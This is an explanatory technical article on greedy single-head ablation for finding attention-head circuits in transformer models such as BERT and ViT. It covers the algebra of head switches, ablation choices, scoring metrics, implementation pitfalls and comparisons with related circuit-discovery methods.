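# Greedy single-head ablation for extracting circuits from transformer models

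## Attention heads, circuits and ablation

Greedy single-head ablation is a procedure for finding the part of a transformer that a particular task needs. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models and many image classifiers, do much of their work in small parallel units called attention heads. In each round, the procedure tries switching off each remaining head on its own, then permanently removes the one whose absence leaves the model with the best score on the task. It repeats this until it has removed a set number of heads (the head budget, B). The order of removal ranks the heads from least to most useful. Researchers call the remaining heads the circuit for that task.

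Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) give the full algorithm in an appendix to *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*. They wanted fast classifiers that still give reliable uncertainty estimates, and they used the algorithm to decide which heads they could remove.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer treats its input as a sequence of positions, one for each word fragment of a text or each square patch of an image, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every position. BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, and ViT-B/16, an image classifier that cuts pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, both have 12 layers and use vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and then the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, processes each position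 separately.

Neither block overwrites the vectors it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. If X is the matrix of vectors entering a layer, with one row per position, the layer computes

$$Y = X + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad X_{\text{next}} = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Y))$$

where MHA stands for multi-head attention and LN for layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size. (BERT normalises after each addition instead of before it. The sum over heads derived below holds either way.)

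Each layer only adds to the vectors it receives, so the vectors at any depth are the sum of the original input vectors and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and they describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers have no other way to send results to one another, so anything a head contributes to the final answer has to pass through the residual stream.

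Each attention block contains several heads, 12 per layer in BERT-base and ViT-B/16. A head multiplies the incoming vectors by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each position. It then compares queries with keys to decide how much each position should draw from every other, and mixes the values in those proportions:

$$A_h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_h K_h^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad Z_h = A_h V_h$$

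Here $d_k$ is the width of one head (768 / 12 = 64 numbers), and the softmax turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to copy information from some positions to others. For example, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) studied a transformer that had to recall a codeword from earlier in its input. Four heads in the first layer put 42 to 95 times as much attention on the codeword's first appearance as uniform attention would have.

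Textbook descriptions of the last step make the heads look entangled. The layer lays the 12 outputs side by side to form vectors of 768 numbers again, then multiplies the result by one large shared matrix, $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is only a convenient way to run the computation on hardware. Cut $W_O$ into one block of 64 rows per head, and the product falls apart into a sum:

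$$\mathrm{MHA} = [\,Z_1 \; Z_2 \cdots Z_H\,]\,W_O + b = \sum_{h=1}^{H} Z_h W_O^{(h)} + b$$

The constant b is a bias vector that depends on no head, so each head adds its own term to the layer's output and can be removed separately. The heads in a layer work in parallel from the same input, so removing one term leaves the other eleven unchanged. However, the changed sum passes to the MLP and to every later layer, where the heads then compute from a different input.

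Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a switch into this sum:

$$\mathrm{MHA} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h \, Z_h W_O^{(h)} + b, \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

The model is intact when every $\xi_h$ is 1, and setting $\xi_h$ to 0 turns off head $h$. Any choice of which heads to keep in a 144-head model is therefore a string of 144 zeros and ones.

### Ablation and the score

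Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, as the switch above does. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. The usual reason for preferring the mean, given by Kadem and Zheng (2026) in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, is that a sudden zero can push the model into internal states that never arise in normal use, so a drop in performance may be partly due to the unusual state.

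The choice of ablation method depends on what the experimenter wants to know. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zero ablation to test whether a behaviour survives the complete loss of some heads, and does not claim that it isolates a head's exact causal effect. Its mean-ablation variants often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. Zero ablation also suits pruning, because zeroing a head's term in the sum produces the same outputs as deleting the head. Gabetni and colleagues, who eventually delete the heads, therefore use zeros throughout.

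The search also needs a score, S, to keep high. Almost any result of a test run can serve as S. Michel and colleagues used accuracy for BERT and BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, for a translation model. Gabetni and colleagues used three scores: accuracy on ordinary images or sentences, success at distinguishing inputs unlike the training data from ordinary ones (out-of-distribution, or OOD, detection), and the average of the two. They measured OOD detection by AUROC, on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. One evaluation is a run of the model over the whole scoring dataset with a given set of heads off, and it yields one value of S.

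The circuit this method finds depends on the score S, so a different score can yield a different set of heads from the same network.

### Circuits as sets and circuits as graphs

The word "circuit" comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces the term from 2020 work on image models, where a circuit was a set of connections between features (patterns that a network responds to), to its later use for connections between whole components such as attention heads and MLP blocks. Most current definitions use this broader sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and the benchmark *MIB* (2025) both define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.

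A circuit in this sense includes the connections, or edges, between its components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a search that prunes edges, and ran it on GPT-2 Small. This language model has 144 heads, but its graph had about 32,000 edges at the level of detail used in the paper. ACDC kept 68 of them for the task of completing sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a plausible later year.

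Greedy head ablation returns a list of heads, which is coarser than a graph. If a head in layer 2 and another in layer 7 both survive, the layer-7 head may depend on what the layer-2 head wrote into the residual stream, or the two may contribute to the answer independently. The list is the same in both cases. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) makes the general point that a mask over nodes cannot distinguish circuits with the same components but different connections. The search also excludes the MLP blocks, which all stay on. The algorithm therefore supports only the claim that the surviving heads, together with every MLP and all the existing connections, are enough to keep the score up. This is weaker than finding a circuit as Gabetni and colleagues define it, a subgraph that carries out a meaningful piece of computation.

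*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the standard check for a proposed circuit, which is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives, often with a threshold of 80% or more. Greedy ablation performs a version of this check as it runs, since the winning score in its last round is measured with all B heads off. But it measures that score on the same data it used to choose the heads, so the check is easier to pass than it would be on new data.

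Even methods that return sets of heads can define "circuit" differently. *HeadMap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the heads whose masking does the most harm, so its circuit is a set of heads that the model cannot easily do without. Gabetni and colleagues keep whatever remains after the harmless removals, which gives a set that is enough for adequate performance. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) looks for the smallest set of heads such that any K of them, added back to the rest of the model, restore performance to a chosen level. The necessary and sufficient sets differ when heads duplicate each other. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone does little harm, so neither looks necessary, but a set that is enough for adequate performance must still include one of them.

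### A search over subsets

With these definitions the problem is easy to state. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all heads, L layers times H heads per layer, and let $M_{\setminus R}$ be the model with the heads in R switched off. The task is to find

$$R^{*} = \underset{R \subset \mathcal{H},\; |R| = B}{\arg\max}\; S(M_{\setminus R})$$

and the circuit is whatever R* leaves behind. Other questions about heads have the same form. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), for instance, searches for a small set of heads whose removal makes a language model better at a task, and picks the set on one batch of data and tests it on another to guard against overfitting.

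Solving the problem exactly is infeasible because there are too many subsets of heads to test. BERT-base and ViT-B/16 each have 12 × 12 = 144 heads, which gives 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, subsets. Fixing the number of heads to remove still leaves too many. Gabetni and colleagues kept an average of 8 heads per layer in ViT-B/16 on ImageNet images, which means removing 48 of the 144, and there are roughly 4.5 × 10^38 ways to choose those 48. Testing them all at a thousand evaluations per second would take on the order of 10^28 years. The number of subsets is far greater for larger models such as LLaMA2-7B, the language model that Wang and colleagues studied, which has 1,024 heads.

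The size of the search space matters because the effects of removing heads do not always add up. When two heads are duplicates, removing either one has little effect until the other is gone. Measuring each head once, in 144 evaluations, and discarding the 48 that mattered least could therefore remove both duplicates. Kadem and Zheng make the broader point that importance in such cases belongs to the interaction between components, not to any one of them.

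Practical methods therefore don't guarantee finding the best subset. Greedy ablation measures the effects of real removals but looks only one step ahead. It compares at most 144 candidates in a round and measures the remaining heads again after each removal. A method that needs less computation estimates the effect of removal from gradients, the derivatives that training already uses. The derivative of the loss (the error that training minimises) with respect to the switch $\xi_h$ gives the model's response to turning head h down very slightly, and a single forward and backward pass computes it for every head at once. The method then extrapolates from this slight change to estimate the effect of full removal.

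The gradient estimate also needs a loss that changes smoothly. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, and AUROC only on how inputs rank, so both stay flat under a tiny change and then jump, which makes their derivatives useless here. Removing a head and measuring the effect works with any score. Methods that search over edges also either measure effects or estimate them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* explains that edge activation patching measures the effect of ablating a connection, while edge attribution patching approximates that effect with gradients to save computation.

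### From head pruning to the greedy loop

Kadem and Zheng credit Michel and colleagues with introducing zero ablation of attention heads. In the 2019 paper, Michel and colleagues first masked each of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder, one at a time. Only 8 of these removals changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount, and half of those raised it. They then removed many heads together. They judged a combinatorial search impractical because of the number of heads and the time each evaluation takes, so they removed heads in the order given by a gradient-based importance score. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance dropped noticeably.

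*HeadMap* (ICLR 2025) went back to measuring the effect of removing heads. Wang and colleagues chose heads layer by layer, keeping those chosen in earlier layers masked so that each measurement accounted for the earlier masking. They wanted to find the heads that matter most for a task and then strengthen them through fine-tuning.

The most reliable technique for estimating uncertainty is the deep ensemble, which trains several copies of a network separately and averages their predictions, but this takes several times the computation of one model. Gabetni and colleagues propose a substitute that needs less, Hydra Ensembles, which prunes different heads from copies of a single trained model, usually three, and merges the copies into one network. They argue that common pruning methods can preserve accuracy while damaging calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often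 it is right. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the loss, pruning does more harm on noisy data than on clean data. The proof applies to any pruning that meets those assumptions, however the heads are chosen, so their preference for circuits rests on experiments. They reason that because pruning can damage uncertainty estimates, the score used to select heads should include a measure of uncertainty, and only heads that aren't needed to maintain that score should be removed.

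Their main text calls this step the HeadMap method. Their appendix gives a different algorithm, which they describe as inspired by Wang and colleagues. It searches the whole model instead of moving layer by layer, and it removes the least useful heads, whereas HeadMap selects the most useful. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a more recent paper, reverses the order of removal. At each step, its greedy search suppresses whichever remaining head causes the largest further drop.

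## Switching off one head and scoring the model

Every measurement in the greedy search requires turning one head off and then on again. Gabetni and colleagues do this by editing a single weight matrix, the output projection $W_O$ of the head's layer.

### The switch

Number the heads in a layer from 0, each 64 entries wide. Head h fills entries 64h to 64h + 63 of the concatenated vector, so rows 64h to 64h + 63 of $W_O$ multiply that head's output and no other's. A measurement then takes four steps:

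1. Copy those 64 rows to a temporary store.
2. Overwrite them with zeros.
3. Evaluate the model and record S.
4. Copy the saved rows back.

With the rows at zero, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{MHA}_{\setminus h} = \sum_{j \neq h} Z_j W_O^{(j)} + Z_h \cdot 0 + b = \mathrm{MHA} - Z_h W_O^{(h)}$$

Switching off a head removes its term and leaves the other heads' terms unchanged. The result still has one vector of 768 numbers per position, so the layer can add it to the residual stream as usual. Permanently removing a head takes the same steps except step 4.

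Setting a head's query weights to zero would not switch it off. Every comparison with a key would give zero, the softmax would turn these equal values into equal weights, and the head would still write an average over all positions. Editing the output projection avoids this problem because the projection comes after the averaging. It is also outside the fused attention kernels, GPU routines that compute a layer's heads in one operation and leave no convenient place to intervene, so the same switch works across many architectures.

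In PyTorch, the programmer needs to clone the rows when saving them, because a slice of a matrix shares memory with the matrix. Without the clone, step 2 zeroes the saved rows too, step 4 restores zeros, and every head tried stays off for the rest of the search.

### Rows on paper, columns in code

In the product $Z W_O$, a head's slice of $W_O$ is a block of rows. PyTorch's standard linear layer stores the transpose of $W_O$, with one row per output and one column per input, so in code the same slice is a block of columns. Gabetni and colleagues give the operation as `W[:, s:e]`, which correctly selects columns in this layout. Their accompanying formula also uses column blocks but omits the transpose. As written, it multiplies a matrix with 64 columns by one with 768 rows, which is impossible.

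Slicing $W_O$ along the wrong axis is an easy mistake to miss because the matrix is square, so the code raises no error, and the score looks plausible. Instead of one head, this switches off 64 of the 768 output channels, each of which mixes all 12 heads. Moving code between models can introduce the mistake, since the widely used Hugging Face version of GPT-2 stores this matrix the other way round, with the head's slice in rows.

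Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, measured the effect of zeroing output channels by mistake. The faulty code, from an existing implementation that Huang was auditing, zeroed the 64 channels of the attention block's output whose position matched the head's number. By then the projection had already mixed the heads. The corrected version zeroed the head's 64 entries just before the projection, which gives the same result as zeroing its rows of $W_O$.

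Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using a copying task. Each prompt listed four common words, then repeated the first three, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples and used 100 to select heads and the other 100 to test the selection. Huang measured a head's effect as the fall in the log-probability of the correct word when that head was switched off.

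On the selection half, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.110. The two versions shared none of their five most important heads. DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads, gave a correlation of 0.001 and again no shared head in the top five. Both models belong to one family and the task is artificial, but the result should generalise, because nothing in the architecture ties output channels 0 to 63 to head 0. The near-zero correlation is consistent with the algebra. It is more worrying that the faulty code ran normally and returned a complete ranking.

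Direct tests catch the error. Huang's code checks on a small model that the switch zeroes the requested head's entries in the input to the projection and leaves every other entry unchanged. It also checks that turning the switch off restores the original output exactly. If an implementation edits weights, an equivalent test compares the ablated layer's output with the intact output minus $Z_h W_O^{(h)}$.

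### Switching off and cutting out

Zeroing rows saves no computation, because the model still calculates the head's queries, keys, attention weights and values before multiplying the result by zero. Gabetni and colleagues accept this during the search because every matrix keeps its size and any head can be restored. After the search, they rebuild each attention layer with smaller matrices, cutting the removed heads' slices out of the query, key, value and output weights and their biases.

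Each head in ViT-B/16 has 64 × 768 weights in each of the four attention matrices, 196,608 in total, so rebuilding the model without 48 heads removes about 9.4 million parameters. This matches the reported fall from 86.57 to 77.13 million. Those 48 are a third of the heads but contain only 11% of the parameters, since most of the other parameters are in the MLPs. Multiply-add operations fell by a similar share, from 17.58 to 15.48 billion.

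The time saved depended on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the full test run fell from 31.27 to 28.47 seconds, roughly in line with the operations saved. In 16-bit arithmetic, it fell from 23.07 to 13.20 seconds. The number of operations fell by only 12%, so much of this 43% cut in time probably comes from how the rebuilt layers run on the GPU.

### What to put in the head's place

Zero is only one possible replacement for a head's output. To see how it differs from the mean, split what the head writes at a given position into a constant part and a part that varies with the input, as *Thinking Sparks!* does:

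$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both the constant part $\mu_h$ and the input-dependent part $\delta_h(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$. Some of the constant part is built into the weights. In models like BERT and ViT-B/16, the values include a bias vector, which passes through the head unchanged for every input because the attention weights add up to one.

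Zero ablation and mean ablation can therefore rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose one head writes nearly the same large vector for every input, while a second writes vectors that vary a lot between inputs but average to zero. Zero-ablating the first head may damage the model more because it removes the large constant, even though that constant carries no information about the input. Mean ablation would leave the first head's output almost unchanged, so it would rank the second head higher.

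Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe zero as an arbitrary reference point. They prefer mean ablation or resample ablation, which inserts the component's output from a different input. Both preserve the part of the output that stays constant across the chosen dataset. If every sentence in the dataset ends where a person's name should come next, a head that signals "a name goes here" produces that signal every time, so the mean over those sentences preserves it, while the mean over general text would not.

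Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can resemble a signal for some other input or clash with what the remaining components have computed. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. To reduce spoofing as far as possible, Li and Janson replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

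$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M_{h \to a}(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M_{h \to a}$ is the model with head $h$'s output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far its predictions move from those of the intact model. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can give a lower expected loss than $a^{*}$. Resampling can't either, because it chooses the replacement independently of the input. Its expected loss is therefore an average over constants, which is never below the minimum. There is no formula for $a^{*}$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

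They compared the methods on GPT-2 small by ablating single attention heads and MLP blocks while the model completed sentences like "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Ann gave the apple to". They used counterfactual ablation as the reference, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) |
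|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. The ranking from zero ablation also agreed least with the reference. Counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth, and the figures combine heads with MLP blocks, which the greedy search never removes. Still, the figures are a good reason not to treat the effect of zeroing a head as a measure of how much information it carried.

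When the goal is pruning, however, zeroing a head is equivalent to deleting it. Any spoofing damage during the search will also occur in the pruned model, so the search should count it. A head may survive because later layers rely on its constant output, even if that output carries no information about the input. If the constant is the same at every position, a pruner could remove the head and add the constant to the layer's bias b, which preserves it without extra computation at inference.

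Optimal ablation is poorly suited to greedy search because the best constants depend on which other components are switched off, so each candidate would need its own round of gradient descent. Li and Janson rule out combining it with ACDC's edge-by-edge search for this reason.

Mean ablation also has practical problems, since it needs a suitable dataset to average over. *Thinking Sparks!* tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solving competition maths, where prompts vary widely in length and content. Mean-ablating five heads linked to reasoning lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating five heads from the base model's circuit. The paper uses this result to justify zero ablation. But the result doesn't show that zero ablation was more accurate, since the two groups of heads may have carried similar amounts of input-specific information.

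Miller and colleagues found that such choices also affect evaluations of whole circuits. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same ablation method. When they varied the method on published circuits, the measured faithfulness (how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's performance) often changed substantially. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. Their experiments concentrate on mean and resample ablation, so they don't measure how far Gabetni and colleagues' circuits would change with another replacement. The results do imply that "the circuit for accuracy" is an incomplete description unless it includes the replacement used.

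### Letting later heads react

An experimenter also has to decide whether switching off a head may change the attention weights of later heads. A later head's output is $Z_j = A_j V_j$, where $A_j$ contains its attention weights and $V_j$ its values. In full ablation, every later layer recomputes everything from the changed residual stream, so both $A_j$ and $V_j$ can change. In pattern-preserving ablation, the experimenter first runs the intact model and records all its attention weights, then runs it again with the head off and forces every other head to use the recorded weights, so only $V_j$ can change.

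*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers that continue repeated sequences. The earlier head copies information about the previous word into each position. The later head, called an induction head, uses this information to find where the current word appeared before, and raises the probability of the word that followed it. The paper's evidence includes more than 50,000 head ablations.

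When a later head depends on an earlier one to find the right position, full ablation of the earlier head stops the later one from finding it, so both look important. Pattern-preserving ablation freezes the attention weights at their values from the intact run. The later head then still attends to the right position, and the earlier head can seem to contribute almost nothing. This method is useful for isolating the content a head passes on from its influence on where other heads attend. The greedy search rightly uses full ablation, because a pruned model has no intact run to supply the attention weights.

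### The three scores

The simplest of Gabetni and colleagues' three scores is accuracy, $S_{\text{acc}}$, the share of ordinary inputs that the ablated model classifies correctly.

The OOD score, $S_{\text{ood}}$, starts from the model's confidence. A classifier's final softmax gives each class a probability, and the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, serves as the confidence c(x). A good detector should be more confident on ordinary inputs than on unfamiliar ones. AUROC measures how often this holds across all pairs of n ordinary inputs $x_i$ and m OOD inputs $u_j$:

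$$S_{\text{ood}} = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i) > c(u_j)\big]$$

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 on three ordinary images and 0.70 and 0.40 on two OOD images. The model is more confident on the ordinary image in five of the six ordinary-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A pair with equal confidences would count as half.

The combined score is the average, $S_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{\text{acc}} + S_{\text{ood}})$, which weights accuracy and AUROC equally. None of the three scores measures calibration directly, although concern about calibration partly motivated the method. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so removing a head could make the model overconfident on every input without changing the score, as long as the order stayed the same.

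On ImageNet, each circuit did better at the task whose score was used to select it. With an average of 8 heads per layer left in ViT-B/16, the circuit selected for accuracy classified 73.41% of test images correctly, compared with 71.11% for the circuit selected for OOD detection. The OOD circuit had the higher average AUROC, 81.89% compared with 80.80%.

The search uses S only to compare candidates, so it needs no derivatives. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores would lead to the same removals. The score could come from a program that checks the model's answers, as long as it returns a number.

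### Steps and ties

Accuracy on n examples can change only in steps of 1/n. To monitor training on ImageNet, Gabetni and colleagues set aside 500 images, 1% of the official validation set. For SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, they set aside 3,000 sentences. If a search scored accuracy on sets of these sizes, the score would change in steps of 0.2 percentage points for ImageNet and about 0.03 for SST-2.

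Steps of 0.2 points are coarse for ranking 144 heads. If no single removal changes accuracy by more than one point in either direction, there are only eleven possible scores, so some heads must tie. Ties do occur in practice on small test sets. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that zeroing either of two different groups of heads in a 7-billion-parameter model gave 53.3% on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems. The intact model scored 40.0%.

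Gabetni and colleagues' algorithm replaces the current best only when a new score is strictly higher, so when heads tie, it removes the one it tried first. If the program goes through the layers from first to last, ties lead it to remove heads from earlier layers, and part of the ranking reflects the order of the loop.

A narrow lead is little more reliable than a tie. All candidates are scored on the same examples, so the gap between two of them depends only on the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are ten such examples, and one candidate gets six right and the other gets the remaining four, the lead on 500 images is 0.4 percentage points, and a different sample could easily reverse it.

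AUROC has much finer steps because it counts pairs. With 500 ordinary and 500 OOD images there are 250,000 pairs, so exact ties are rare. In the combined score, AUROC separates candidates with equal accuracy. Another option is to score the log-probability of the correct answer, which falls when the model becomes less confident in that answer, even if its top answer stays the same. Huang chose this measure partly because accuracy is uninformative close to 0% or 100%.

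### Keeping the scoring data out of the tests

$S_{\text{ood}}$ and $S_{\text{avg}}$ need examples of unfamiliar inputs, and a search can overfit to those examples, so it might keep heads that are good at recognising one dataset and little else. Gabetni and colleagues used a single OOD dataset for each search: OpenImage-O for ImageNet, Tiny-ImageNet for CIFAR-100 (a set of small images in 100 classes), and AG's News (a collection of news articles) for SST-2.

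They then left these datasets out of their final results. For the two image tasks, the search used validation subsets from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection, which contain different images from the benchmark's test sets. Excluding the whole dataset is stricter than excluding only the images used in the search, because test images from the same source would resemble them. They tested the ImageNet circuits on four other OOD datasets, including close-up textures and the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist, and the CIFAR-100 circuits on five, including handwritten digits and house numbers. The reported AUROC therefore measures whether heads chosen with one kind of unfamiliar input also help with other kinds.

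## The greedy loop, step by step

With a switch for every head and a score for every setting of the switches, the search itself needs only a few lines. Here is Algorithm 1 of Gabetni and colleagues in simplified form, plus a list that records the order of removal:

```
candidates = every head in every layer
order = empty list

repeat B times:
    for each head in candidates:
        switch the head off
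        score[head] = S(model)
        switch the head back on
    weakest = the head with the highest score
    switch weakest off for good
    move weakest from candidates to order
```

Each trial restores its head, so all candidates in a round start from the same model, with the heads from earlier rounds still off. If $R_t$ is the set of heads that are off after round t, and $R_0$ is empty, the rule is

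$$h_t = \underset{h \notin R_{t-1}}{\arg\max}\; S\big(M_{\setminus (R_{t-1} \cup \{h\})}\big), \qquad R_t = R_{t-1} \cup \{h_t\}$$

and the circuit is every head outside $R_B$.

A head's score in a trial is the score of the model without it, so a higher score means the head is less useful. All trials in a round start from the same model, so the head with the highest score is the one whose removal raises S the most or, if no removal raises S, lowers it the least. The loop therefore removes the least useful head first. Ranking heads by the size of the change regardless of its sign would be a mistake, because a head whose removal lowers the score by ten points would rank high for removal but should stay. A programmer who uses a loss as S needs to negate it, or the loop will remove the most valuable head in every round.

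Removing a head can raise the score well above the intact model's. Gabetni and colleagues pruned OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, by removing 24 of the 240 heads in its image and text encoders. They used the combined score to select the heads and did not retrain the model. AUROC on unfamiliar images rose from 70.76% to 76.88%, while accuracy averaged over nine datasets fell from 73.65% to 71.91%.

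Because removals are permanent, each smaller set of removed heads is contained in every larger one, so a run that removes 96 heads also produces the results for 24, 48 and 72. To prune r heads, Gabetni and colleagues delete the first r in the order. The loop scores only sets of this kind. In an experiment on what makes ensemble members differ, the same researchers drew 48 heads to prune from a pool of 100, and did this three times, but the loop doesn't score combinations like these.

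### A worked example

This example uses an invented model with four heads, A, B, C and D, that scores 90 when intact. The search will remove three of them. Each number below is the model's score with the listed head off, along with any heads removed in earlier rounds.

| Round | Without A | Without B | Without C | Without D | Head removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 88 | 91 | 80 | C |
| 2 | 90 | 89 | – | 81 | A |
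| 3 | – | 45 | – | 79 | D |

The loop removes C first because the model does slightly better without it. It removes A next, which lowers the score by one point. In both of these rounds, removing B would have lowered the score by only two points, but in round 3 it would cut the score from 90 to 45. Removing D would lower it by 11 points, to 79, so the loop removes D and keeps B.

This is because A and B are duplicates, so B becomes indispensable once A is gone. D has a separate function that contributes 10 or 11 points in every round.

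A one-shot ablation ranking uses only the first row of the table. It ranks the heads C, A, B, D, removes the first three and keeps D, which leaves a score of 45. Both methods remove C and A first, so they would return the same circuit with a budget of two heads, and the whole 34-point difference comes from the third removal.

The loop never scored A alone or C alone, so 79 is the best result it found but may not be the best possible. The ImageNet results may reflect the same limitation. With 48 heads removed and no retraining, the circuit that Gabetni and colleagues selected for the combined score classified 73.61% of test images correctly, slightly more than the 73.41% for the circuit selected for accuracy. If the search reliably found the most accurate set of heads, the circuit selected for accuracy should have done better. The greedy path or noise in the scoring data could explain why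 it didn't.

### Removing the most damaging head first

If the loop picks the lowest score each round instead of the highest, it starts with the head whose removal hurts the model most. In the invented model, it would remove D in round 1, leaving a score of 80. Suppose that with D off, the model scores 79 without A, 78 without B and 81 without C. The loop then removes B in round 2. It removes A in round 3, because with B off, no other head does the job that A and B shared.

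The reversed search ranks D as the most useful head and B as the second. The original search ranked B first and D second, because B was the last head left and D was removed just before it. Reversing the original order therefore doesn't reproduce the new one, and a researcher who wants both rankings has to run both searches.

Removing the least useful head first shows which heads the model can do without and leaves a set that is still enough for the task, so this order suits pruning. Starting instead with the head whose removal does the most damage shows how few heads have to be removed before the model can no longer do the task. This is useful for studying how concentrated an ability is, or for finding heads worth strengthening, as Wang and colleagues did.

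Both published algorithms select the heads with the highest scores, but Gabetni and colleagues maximise accuracy or AUROC, while Wang and colleagues maximise the loss. Anyone adapting code from one to the other has to check whether it records a performance metric or a loss.

### Other procedures called greedy

In computer science, a greedy algorithm takes the option that looks best at each step and never reverses that choice. It may or may not measure the remaining options again after each step, and work on transformer circuits calls both versions greedy.

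Michel and colleagues describe an algorithm that "greedily and iteratively prunes" attention heads. It removes heads in stages, 10% at a time, but ranks them only once, at the start. Wang and colleagues' "simple greedy" baseline takes the eight most critical heads in each of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers. They score each head by masking it alone in the intact model, so this is a one-shot ablation ranking with a quota for each layer.

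*Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recomputes the scores of the remaining heads after every removal until none are left. The scores come from the sizes of gradients for each head's query, key and value projections, without any trial removals. Recomputing scores after each removal and scoring heads by ablation are therefore separate choices, and greedy ablation does both.

Some searches build a circuit by adding heads instead of removing them. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) first ranks heads by path patching, which replaces the signal along one route through the model with the signal from a different input. Starting from the top of this list, the search adds each head that improves the circuit's accuracy, and it stops when the circuit performs nearly as well as the full model. The ranking uses the absolute size of each effect, so a head that hurts performance can rank as high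 as one that helps. The paper warns that the accuracy test may leave out heads whose function is to lower the model's confidence, because adding them does not make the circuit more accurate even though they are part of how the model works. A removal loop that scores accuracy could discard them for the same reason.

The most direct evidence for measuring again after each removal comes from *Hopscotch*, in which Eyceoz, Nayak and colleagues (2025) skip whole attention blocks in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each round they try removing each remaining block separately, briefly training a few scaling factors on the other blocks while leaving the model's weights unchanged. They then remove the block whose absence gives the lowest loss and train the scaling factors for longer before the next round.

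They compared this with a version that measures all the blocks once at the start. After nine removals, the average loss was about 19% lower with repeated measurement (0.2247) than without it (0.2765). Confusingly, they call the version that measures once "full greedy" and the repeated one "iterative greedy". The benefit for single heads could be larger or smaller, because a block is much larger than a head and the scaling factors repair some of the damage.

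### How ACDC differs

ACDC, the edge-pruning search from Conmy and colleagues, also tries removals and makes some of them permanent, but it tries each connection only once, without rounds and without comparing candidates. It starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each component, it takes the incoming connections one by one and replaces what each carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, a version of the input that lacks the feature under study. If the damage is small enough, ACDC removes the connection permanently. Otherwise, it restores the connection.

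The measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let G be the full model, H the part that remains so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same part without the connection on trial. ACDC removes the connection if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

for a threshold τ that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold generally gives a smaller circuit, but the researcher does not know the size in advance.

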